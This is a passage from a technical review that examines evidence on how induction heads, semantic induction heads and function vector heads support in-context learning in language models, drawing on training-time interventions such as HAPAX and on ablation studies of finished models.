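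The heads and the model were also weakest on the same grammatical relation. Modifiers had lower relation indexes than subjects and objects in the heatmaps, and the model was worse at judging modifier pairs. But with only three grammatical relations, the same one would come last in both rankings by chance one time in three. The low index for modifiers may also be an artefact of how the index treats nouns with several modifiers.

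### Which heads the curves show

To show how the heads develop, Ren and colleagues plotted a sample of heads whose relation index rose, so the curves can't show what share of the model's 320 heads rose, fell or stayed level. Some would probably end higher than they began even if training had no tendency to produce heads of this kind. A plot of every head, or of the average across heads, would show whether there is a general trend.

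They also changed the index for this analysis. In the heatmaps, a head's attention to the attended token had to be more than 2.2 times its attention to any other token. For the training curves, that token only had to receive the most attention, because few heads in a barely trained model attend strongly to anything. In InternLM2-1.8B, fewer than 5% of the cases that meet the looser condition also meet the stricter one, so most cases behind the curves would not have counted in the heatmaps.

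In many of those cases, the head may attend to the token barely more than to the others. With 20 tokens in the context, a head qualifies if it gives one token 5.1% of its attention and spreads the rest evenly. The mix of cases also changes as attention becomes more selective during training, so a head's curve could rise because it attends to different tokens, even if what it writes for each token stays the same.

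Curves that rise from the beginning are especially hard to interpret. The grammatical curves use the original words, so an early rise in them could come simply from learning which words often appear together.

### Whether the timing matches

The relation index of some heads starts to rise at step 0, and that of others at step 1,000 or 2,000. Ren and colleagues match the early heads with loss reduction and the later ones with pattern discovery. Because the three levels of in-context learning begin at different times, nearly any starting point in the first 2,000 steps would be close to the start of one of them. The evidence would be stronger if they had predicted which heads would rise when, or had used a head's starting point to predict which task the model would learn next.

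The starting points of the abilities are also uncertain. An answer counts as correct only if the right token is the model's top choice among 92,544 tokens. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of research on how neural networks work internally, note that this kind of accuracy can jump while the probability of the right answer rises smoothly. Aoyama and colleagues saw a mild version of this in a model with 125 million parameters. When the model had to continue a repeated sequence, the average rank of the correct token improved slightly before accuracy rose. If the correct labels were becoming more likely for hundreds of steps before they became the top choice, pattern discovery began earlier than the accuracy curves suggest, and the later group of heads may have formed after it began.

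On the true-or-false tasks, the model begins to answer "true" or "false" only at about step 2,000, and by step 15,000 it still does so only 50% to 70% of the time. A model that used the right format 60% of the time and guessed between the two words would be correct 30% of the time, compared with almost never before. Its accuracy would therefore start rising at about step 2,000 even if it learned nothing about relations. The model also learned the true-or-false format after it had learned the rules of some number tasks, which complicates the idea that the levels follow one another.

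### Whether the tasks need relations

A semantic induction head attends to "wheel" and promotes "car". But after "wheel, car:" the correct answer is "true", and promoting "car" there doesn't help produce it. The head could still help indirectly if, at "car", it attended back to "wheel" and wrote a vector that promotes "car", and a later layer detected that this matches the word already there. However, the relation index measures only a head's direct effect on the logits, so a rising index doesn't show that any later layer uses the information this way.

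The model could also solve the true-or-false tasks with a shortcut. Every false pair is an animal followed by a month, so it can answer "false" whenever it sees a month and "true" otherwise, without relating the two words in a pair. Ren and colleagues describe these tasks as harder than the number tasks, but the fully trained InternLM2-1.8B does better on them, and it doesn't master the number tasks even with 100 examples. We would expect this if the model had found the shortcut, although other explanations are possible. The shortcut wouldn't work if the false pairs were made by shuffling the true ones, as in "wheel, tree" and "leaf, car".

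Literal matching can also solve part of the two-label task. Suppose that 10 of the 20 examples end in a month, each chosen at random from the twelve. If the question also ends in a month, there is a 58% chance ($1 - (11/12)^{10}$) that at least one example ends in the same month. An induction head that matches both the month and the colon would then copy the correct label. Research on literal induction heads has found that many give more weight to longer matches. The same calculation applies to the true-or-false tasks if half of the examples are false.

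The four-label and nine-label tasks are harder to explain this way, because the model needs both words to know the label and an exact pair rarely repeats. But those tasks closely resemble the one that Olsson and colleagues used for their pattern-matching head, which matched by category and also passed the literal test. To solve such a task, a head has to match loosely to find the right example and then copy its label exactly, and the definition of a semantic induction head requires neither.

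If copying a label is part of solving the task, the falling copying scores aren't a sign that the model is getting better at it. The drop may also account for some of the rise in the relation index, because both scores are shares of a head's total boost to the tokens in the context. When a head copies less, a larger share is left for other tokens, including related ones. Ren and colleagues may therefore be reporting one change twice, at least for heads that show both the drop and the rise.

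### What else develops at the same time

A model learns many things in its first few billion tokens. Barez and colleagues report that induction heads and heads that follow grammar can both acquire their functions in the same stretch of training. The model also has to learn what kinds of things words refer to, for example that January and April are months, before it can master the number tasks. Better representations of words would improve its answers. They could also raise the relation index, because a head can promote a verb's likely subject more accurately if earlier layers represent the verb well. Word knowledge could therefore raise both the index and task performance with no causal link between the heads and the tasks.

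Timing can be misleading evidence of what causes in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt followed seven Pythia models through training and found that few-shot accuracy begins to improve at about step 1,000 of 143,000, when induction heads appear. Function vector heads appear only at about step 16,000. This timing suggests that few-shot ability comes from induction heads, but ablation in the finished models shows that it depends mainly on function vector heads. Accuracy keeps rising gradually throughout training, so one mechanism could start the improvement and another complete it.

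Yin and Steinhardt's results also suggest another explanation for the falling copying scores. Many heads that become function vector heads first have high induction scores, which fall as their function vector scores rise. Some of the heads that stop copying in Ren and colleagues' model may be changing in the same way. Confirming this would require calculating function vector scores for that model's checkpoints, because Yin and Steinhardt's induction score measures attention, while the copying score measures what a head writes. Yin and Steinhardt had only eight checkpoints per model, so their step numbers are approximate.

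### One run and no intervention

Ren and colleagues followed one model of about a billion parameters through one training run. Their checkpoints, 200 steps apart, are frequent enough to separate step 400 from step 1,400, but a single run can't show whether the two curves would still line up if either one shifted. Olsson and colleagues could argue that the coincidence was unlikely to be chance because they saw it in dozens of models.

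Varying the batch and context sizes would be an inexpensive way to get more evidence, because Aoyama and colleagues' formula predicts that this changes when literal induction heads form. If the relation index and pattern discovery shifted by different amounts, that would be evidence against the proposed link between them. If they shifted together, they could still have a shared cause, since changing the amount of text in each step affects everything the model learns.

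Intervening on the heads during training is more informative. Barez and colleagues point out that ablating a head in a finished model shows that the model needs the head at that stage, but not that the head's formation caused the ability to develop. The smeared-key experiment provides evidence about that causal link, as does some work on grammar. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) examines models trained to fill in missing words and finds that attention to grammatically related words develops before the models can make difficult grammatical judgements. Barez and colleagues report that the ability arrived later when the researchers suppressed that attention during training. Singh and colleagues (2024), in *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?*, held chosen activations fixed throughout training on synthetic data and identified three smaller circuits that interact to form induction heads.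 Either approach could be adapted to semantic induction heads.

No published study appears to have run even the simpler test of removing heads chosen by their relation index from a finished model. Elhelo and Geva came closest. They ablated heads chosen by a relation score calculated from the heads' weights, but they measured recall of facts, not few-shot learning of a new rule. Other researchers have ablated heads chosen for literal induction. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) selects them by prefix-matching score in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, a larger relative of the model in the heatmaps. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) selects the top 2% of heads in each layer by copying score, in models of 0.13 to 1 billion parameters, the closest in size to Ren and colleagues' own. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context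 Learning in Language Models* (2026), Kapl, Maile and colleagues tracked induction heads through training and ablated them at the end, in models of up to 3 billion parameters. All the tools for the missing experiment therefore exist, and Ren and colleagues' tasks could serve as the test.

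## What happens when induction is removed

Researchers have tested how important literal induction is by changing training so that learning it does little to lower the loss, or by switching off heads in a trained model.

### Training a model not to copy

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, introduced a training method called HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, the term for a word that occurs only once in a text. The method drops the training loss on every token that an induction head could have predicted. With $x_j$ for the token at position $j$, the dropped positions are

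$$\mathcal{M} = \{\, j : (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \text{ for some } i < j \,\}$$

Şahin and colleagues trained one model with a special rule and one without it. If a story contains "Mr Dursley" twice, the rule gives the model no credit for predicting the second "Dursley". Both models had 1 billion parameters and 128 heads, started from the same random seed, and trained on 41.7 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text collection. The rule dropped 13.2 billion of those tokens, or 31.7%.

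HAPAX's rule removes the reward for copying and also teaches the model to avoid it. At every position that still counts toward the loss, the correct token has never followed the current one before, so an induction head that copies there is always wrong. This matters for the few-shot results.

The copying test was to predict the last token of a repeated sequence of 25 random tokens. By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66% below the ordinary model's. The smaller number of tokens counted in the loss doesn't explain this. A control run that dropped the same number of positions at random had 93.5% accuracy at step 5,000, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for HAPAX. Twelve heads in the ordinary model reached prefix-matching scores above 0.8, all early in training, compared with only one in the HAPAX model. Of the ten HAPAX heads with the highest scores, six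 lowered the probability of the token they should have copied.

The HAPAX model still copies a little. If the ordinary model stayed near 94% to the end, a 66% drop would leave the HAPAX model at about 30%, more than twice its score at step 5,000. The experiment therefore shows what happens when literal induction is weak and slow to form, not when it is absent.

Şahin and colleagues first tried more direct methods, which failed. When they penalised the prefix-matching attention pattern on the training text, prefix-matching scores fell, but the model copied anyway by attending to neighbouring positions. When they reset the weights of each induction head as it formed, a model with 160 million parameters ended up with three times as many induction heads. The first failure is a reason for caution in ablation studies, because a head with a low prefix-matching score can still take part in literal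 copying.

### Answers that aren't in the prompt

The main test used 34 abstractive tasks, such as country to capital, with five examples in each prompt. Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so a model can score points by copying one from an earlier example. A second version of the test kept the correct answer out of the examples. The table gives average accuracy in percent. The last column is for a stricter form of HAPAX that also drops similar tokens.

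| Tasks | Ordinary model | HAPAX | Stricter HAPAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 34, answer may appear in the examples | 20.6 | 19.5 | 10.9 |
| All 34, answer kept out | 15.1 | 22.1 | 12.8 |
| Word forms and meanings (4), answer kept out | 30.3 | 39.9 | 18.3 |
| Translation into English (8), answer kept out | 4.3 | 6.1 | 7.9 |
| Knowledge (11), answer kept out | 12.4 | 21.4 | 12.9 |
| Spelling and letter rules (8), answer kept out | 25.7 | 31.7 | 19.1 |
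| Classifying sentences (3), answer kept out | 4.7 | 18.1 | 1.1 |

The gap between 22.1% and 15.1% overstates the HAPAX model's advantage because one of the tasks is to label a text as positive or negative. When the correct label is kept out of the examples, all five carry the wrong one, and a model that has learned to avoid copying will tend to output the other label regardless of the text. The HAPAX model scored 36.8% on this task and the ordinary model 2.7%. In a larger pair, with 2.8 billion parameters, the HAPAX model scored 86.7% and the ordinary model 20.6%.

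Tasks on word forms, word meanings and translation give a fairer comparison, because their answers rarely repeat and the scores are almost the same in both versions of the test. The HAPAX model did better on both groups, getting 78.2% of past tenses right, compared with 55.3% for the ordinary model, and 42.3% of capitals, compared with 29.6%. The tasks closest to semantic induction are much less informative because both models scored so low. The HAPAX model found 2.4% of synonyms and the ordinary model 1.2%.

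These results come from a single run of each model. Two more pairs, trained with different seeds and on different hardware, showed similar patterns. In both pairs, few-shot accuracy with the answer kept out of the prompt stayed below 3% until step 3,000, then rose in the ordinary and HAPAX models together. The 2.8-billion-parameter HAPAX model also kept its few-shot ability, averaging 25.2% on the standard prompts, compared with 23.0% for the ordinary model.

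This is good evidence that a model can learn abstractive tasks without many strong literal induction heads suddenly appearing. It also weakens arguments based on timing, including Ren and colleagues' argument for semantic heads, because a change that normally comes before few-shot learning turned out not to be necessary for it.

Fuzzy induction is still possible under the exact-match rule. If a text says that a doctor laughed and later that a physician laughed, the second "laughed" still counts towards the loss, because "physician laughed" is a new pair. A head that matches "physician" with "doctor" therefore helps reduce the training loss, and the HAPAX model may have learned few-shot tasks partly with such heads.

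The rule restricts semantic heads even less, because it doesn't discourage a head from attending to "France" and promoting "Paris" when the pair is new. Şahin and colleagues found that concept induction heads and function vector heads both formed in the HAPAX model, and that its few-shot accuracy depended on the function vector heads. They didn't calculate a relation index, but they released their checkpoints, so other researchers could test whether semantic heads form at the usual point in training when literal induction is weak.

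### Dropping similar tokens as well

"National" with and without a leading space are separate tokens, but their embeddings in the ordinary model have a cosine similarity of 0.84. The exact rule treats them as different, so a model could still learn to copy one as the other. The stricter version, Thresholded-HAPAX, drops a position if its token and the one before it each have a similarity above 0.3 to the corresponding token in an earlier pair. At this threshold, a token is similar to about four others on average.

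The rule is close to Olsson and colleagues' definition of fuzzy induction, with a fixed measure of similarity, so it is the closest thing to a training-time test of fuzzy heads. It dropped 21.8 billion tokens, or 52.5%, and performance on random repetition was 89% lower than the ordinary model's.

Without induction, few-shot accuracy fell to 10.9% on the standard prompts and to 12.8% with the answer kept out, both below the ordinary model's accuracy. On standard prompts, accuracy fell sharply for plurals (from 63.9% to 23.4%) and past tenses (from 55.3% to 38.9%). But the model without induction did better than the ordinary one on synonyms (3.7% against 1.2%), antonyms (7.3% against 0.7%) and translation from Spanish (14.2% against 7.0%). Accuracy on matching countries to their capitals was unchanged at about 29%.

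If few-shot learning of word meanings depended on fuzzy induction between similar tokens, performance on synonyms and translations should have dropped most. The gains may come mainly from fewer copying errors. Körner and colleagues found that a model often repeats the word it should translate, and a model trained against copying would do this less. So the gains don't show that the stricter training improved the model's grasp of meaning.

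The same avoidance may explain the drops in few-shot performance. In the translation prompts, the input word and the answer both follow a quotation mark. In text laid out like this, the stricter rule discourages a model from writing a token that resembles the input, and plurals and past tenses usually do resemble it. Another explanation is that the model had less to learn from, because only 19.9 billion tokens counted towards its loss. Şahin and colleagues ran the random-dropping control at the lower rate of 31.7% and only for 5,000 steps, so they didn't measure how much few-shot ability falls when 52.5% of tokens are dropped at random. They argue that the model isn't simply undertrained because its score on capitals didn't change, but one task can't rule this out for the others.

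The stricter rule also covers only some fuzzy matching because it compares embeddings of single tokens. It misses synonyms that span several tokens and words that become alike only after a few layers of processing. Training could still reinforce a head like Olsson and colleagues' pattern-matching head, which uses the whole line to group "January" with "April", whenever the similarity between the words' embeddings falls below the threshold.

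### What the token-loss difference measures

Olsson and colleagues' evidence for induction heads relies on the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In the extra runs by Şahin and colleagues, this gap jumped to 0.45 nats by step 1,600 in ordinary models and then settled at 0.42. In HAPAX models it stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then turned negative, so they predicted late tokens worse than early ones. By this measure, HAPAX models have no in-context learning, although they do few-shot tasks about as well as ordinary models.

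The researchers then recalculated the gap using only texts in which induction could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token. The ordinary model no longer showed a sudden jump, and its gap was statistically indistinguishable from the HAPAX model's. The jump in the standard measure therefore mostly reflects the model learning to copy, which helps with nearly a third of the tokens in the Pile.

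A separate problem is that the token-loss difference can grow when a model gets worse. In ablations by Olsson and colleagues, removing most heads other than induction heads from their small models appeared to increase the difference. They explain that a model can predict some tokens from either general knowledge or earlier text, so damaging the general knowledge leaves more for the earlier text to contribute. For example, if a model's losses at the two positions rise from 4.0 and 3.6 to 5.0 and 4.3, it has become worse at both, but the difference has grown from 0.4 to 0.7.

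A smaller token-loss difference after removing induction heads is evidence that a model uses literal induction to predict repeated text. But the difference can't distinguish a fuzzy or semantic head from any other component that helps more with late tokens than with early ones.

### Adding copying to the training text

In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz did the opposite by adding snippets of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens to the training text. They started with one snippet for every two texts and reduced the rate to zero by the end of training. In models with 0.13 and 0.5 billion parameters, strong induction heads appeared two or three layers earlier than in models trained without the snippets. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained without them had the stronger heads in its early peaks.

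Training on repeated snippets didn't improve few-shot learning. On 14 standard benchmarks, the largest models trained with and without them scored within a few tenths of a point of each other. On 19 simpler tasks, such as capitalising a word, the ordinary 1-billion-parameter model did best. Sabry and Belz then ablated the top 2% of induction heads in each layer, which lowered the average score on these tasks by 19.5% in the ordinary model and 14.5% in the model trained on repeated snippets. Ablating random heads lowered it by 4.0% and 2.6%, respectively. A model therefore doesn't necessarily depend on its strong induction heads.

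The snippets replaced some natural text and made the models slightly worse at predicting ordinary writing, which may have hidden any benefit from stronger induction. Several of the simpler tasks require the model to pick a word from a list in the prompt, which is a form of copying, so the ablation losses may come from those tasks. The snippets contain only random tokens, so the experiment tests literal heads and gives no reason to expect more fuzzy or semantic ones.

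### Removing literal induction heads from finished models

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova ranked heads by prefix matching on random tokens and replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% (about 10 or 31 heads in Llama-3-8B) with averages. The tasks use the arbitrary labels "Foo" and "Bar". In one task, "Foo" marks sequences with a repeated pattern, such as X H X H, and "Bar" marks random letters. In another, "Foo" marks a fruit followed by an animal and "Bar" marks a piece of furniture followed by a profession. A four-way version adds two more labels. The table gives Llama-3-8B's accuracy in percent, with 10 examples for the two-label tasks and 20 for the four-way task.

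| Task | All heads | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Centre-embedded letters (V G M G V) | 80.4 | 53.0 | 74.6 | 50.7 | 71.5 |
| Word categories, two labels | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Word categories, four labels | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |

Removing 1% of the heads lowers accuracy by up to 31.6 percentage points, and removing 3% reduces accuracy on the letter tasks to chance. Crosbie and Shutova also tested real classification tasks, measuring how much better the models did with ten examples than with none. When the task was to judge whether a sentence is subjective, removing the top 1% of heads cut that improvement by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for random heads.

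The word-category tasks are relevant to fuzzy induction because, in the two-label versions, a question about "mango shark" never comes with an example such as "mango monkey: Foo", so a head can't find the right label by matching the fruit exactly. The model loses 30 points when 3% of heads are removed, which suggests that heads with high literal scores also help with looser matches, as Olsson and colleagues' pattern-matching head does. The small loss at 1% doesn't show that category tasks need these heads less, because the model was almost perfect to begin with, which could hide some of the damage.

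Crosbie and Shutova tested the matching by leaving the heads in place and blocking only their attention from each token to tokens that came right after an earlier token of the same category. In the four-way task, this lowered accuracy to 59.8% for the top 1% of heads and 45.2% for the top 3%, close to the effect of removing them. They take this as evidence for fuzzy prefix matching. But they counted colons as a category, and every label follows a colon, so the block also stopped the last colon from attending to any earlier label. That would hurt any head that reads labels, however it chooses among them. Blocking attention only between word categories would separate this effect from the loss of category matching.

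### A claim of recovery

Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, used similar tasks with Llama-3.1-8B and reported results separately for the half of the inputs that follow the pattern and the half that don't. Removing the top 3% of induction heads reduced recall on the patterned inputs (the share the model labelled correctly) by 75 to 77 percentage points on the letter tasks and by 53 to 63 points on the word-category tasks.

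Doan and colleagues suggest that the model can compensate for missing heads when the repetition is one of meaning. This remark concerns only the inputs without a pattern, where recall went up. A model that loses its ability to spot patterns and answers "Bar" more often will get more of those inputs right without compensating for anything. Because the classes are equal in size, the change in overall accuracy is the average of the two changes:

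| Task | Change with a pattern | Change without | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated letters | −77 | +15 | −31 |
| Recursion (V D D D) | −77 | +19 | −29 |
| Centre-embedded letters | −75 | +38 | −19 |
| Word categories, first set | −53 | +3 | −25 |
| Word categories, second set | −63 | +18 | −22 |

On average, the word-category tasks lose about as much as the letter tasks. This is further evidence that heads with high literal scores contribute to category matching, and there is no sign that the model has separate semantic heads that could take over. Doan and colleagues also found that switching off 250 neurons in the last layers lowered recall on patterned inputs by 38 to 68 points, so these tasks depend on neurons as well as attention heads.

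Ordered recall is a purely literal task. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) measures how often a model that has just recalled one item of a list then recalls the item that followed it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did so with a probability of 0.28 after 50 induction heads were removed, compared with 0.90 after 50 random heads were removed.

### Function vector heads

Some heads carry information about the task itself. In a prompt that lists countries with their capitals, such a head writes something like "give the capital" at the last position, whatever the country is. The sum of these heads' outputs is a function vector:

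$$v(p) = \sum_{h \in H} h(p)$$

where $H$ is the set of function vector heads and $h(p)$ is a head's output at the last token of prompt $p$. As *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) describes, a researcher can scale this vector and add it to the running vector in a prompt with no examples, to see whether the model then does the task. The effect can be large. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports that one such vector raised Gemma 2-2B's accuracy on an abstract rule, called ABA, from 1% to 86%. A random vector of the same size left it at 0.5%. The vector supplies the rule but not the answer. When the researchers disabled nine heads that retrieve the required token, accuracy with the vector fell to 13%.

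Yin and Steinhardt find these heads by shuffling the answers in a prompt, so that its examples no longer demonstrate the task. They then replace one head's output with its average $\bar{h}$ from intact prompts:

$$S_{FV}(h) = p(y \mid \text{shuffled}, h \leftarrow \bar{h}) - p(y \mid \text{shuffled})$$

A high score means the head's output alone restores some of the probability of the correct answer $y$. They calculated this score and the prefix-matching score for every head in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. In seven models, the top 2% of heads on each score did not overlap at all, and in the other five, 5% to 15% overlapped. But the scores are correlated, and in most models a typical function vector head is at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

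Ablating induction heads can also remove some function vector heads. To separate the two effects, Yin and Steinhardt kept the top 2% of function vector heads when they removed induction heads, and kept the top 2% of induction heads when they removed function vector heads. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads this way lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially, and the gap between the two effects grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

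The protection also spares every head that does both jobs well, so if induction helps few-shot learning mainly through those heads, this design can't detect it. The safer conclusion is that large models can learn these tasks without heads that do only induction.

This result and the losses that Crosbie and Shutova found are less contradictory than they look. They didn't protect function vector heads, so some of the damage may come from those. Their tasks also always end with a label that is already in the prompt, so solving them always involves copying, whereas Yin and Steinhardt say the correct answers in their tasks are not in the prompt. The HAPAX results fit this distinction between tasks. On tasks that required picking out a word from the prompt, the HAPAX model did worse than the ordinary model in all but one of the cases with a significant difference. For example, its accuracy at choosing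 the first of three words was 19.1%, against 94.9% for the ordinary model.

*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divides function vector heads into writers, which support the demonstrated answer, and cancellers, which work against it. Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in every setting tested, across three Pythia models and two families of rules. Removing a group of high-scoring heads together can therefore understate what some of them contribute.

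Yin and Steinhardt's result has more than one possible interpretation for fuzzy and semantic heads. A function vector for "capital of" could activate a recall head, which turns "France" into "Paris", at the right moment. Removing either the recall head or the heads that produce the function vector would then break the task. Elhelo and Geva's ablations of capital heads are consistent with this, although their prompts stated the relation in words.

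### Models that reuse their layers

How much a model depends on induction heads also varies with how it is built. In October 2026, Kapl and colleagues compared three 3-billion-parameter models trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The first was an ordinary 36-layer model. The second, the grown model, began with four layers and reached 36 by repeatedly duplicating blocks of layers, which then trained separately. The third, the looped model, ran one block of eight layers twice in each pass.

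Following Yin and Steinhardt's method, the researchers removed either induction heads or function vector heads while keeping the top 2% of the other kind. In all three models, removing function vector heads lowered few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, and the reverse was true for the token-loss difference. At larger ablation sizes, removing induction heads lowered both scores more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one.

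This may be because duplicating the grown model's layers also duplicated its induction heads. Ten of the twelve heads in its top 2% for prefix matching descended from two heads that were already strong when the model had four layers. The damage also depended on position in the text. With 9% of heads removed, the harm from losing function vector heads levelled off after the first few tokens, while the harm from losing induction heads kept growing, as expected if longer texts offer more to copy. In the grown and looped models, losing induction heads eventually did more harm than losing function vector heads.

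These results directly concern literal induction heads. Some of the few-shot losses in the grown and looped models could also come from removing fuzzy matching, because the heads were removed entirely, not just prevented from making exact matches.

### Heads that prefix matching doesn't select

A semantic induction head can score zero on repeated random tokens, because random tokens have no grammar or meaning for it to use. Crosbie and Shutova, Doan and colleagues, and Kapl and colleagues all used that test to choose which induction heads to ablate, so they may have left semantic heads in place and would have removed any only by accident. We don't know how many they removed, because nobody has reported the relation index and the prefix-matching score for the same heads.

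If heads with a high relation index also tend to score well on prefix matching, as function vector heads do, some of the damage in these experiments may come from losing semantic heads. If the two scores are unrelated, the experiments have little bearing on Ren and colleagues' claim. InternLM2-20B would be a convenient model for checking this, because Crosbie and Shutova have already ranked its 2,304 heads and Ren and colleagues used a smaller model from the same family.

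Ablating the heads with the highest relation index while leaving the top induction and function vector heads intact would avoid this uncertainty. Researchers have ablated heads chosen for what they retrieve (with LOCOS) and heads chosen for how they align translations, but without measuring whether the model could still learn a new rule from examples.
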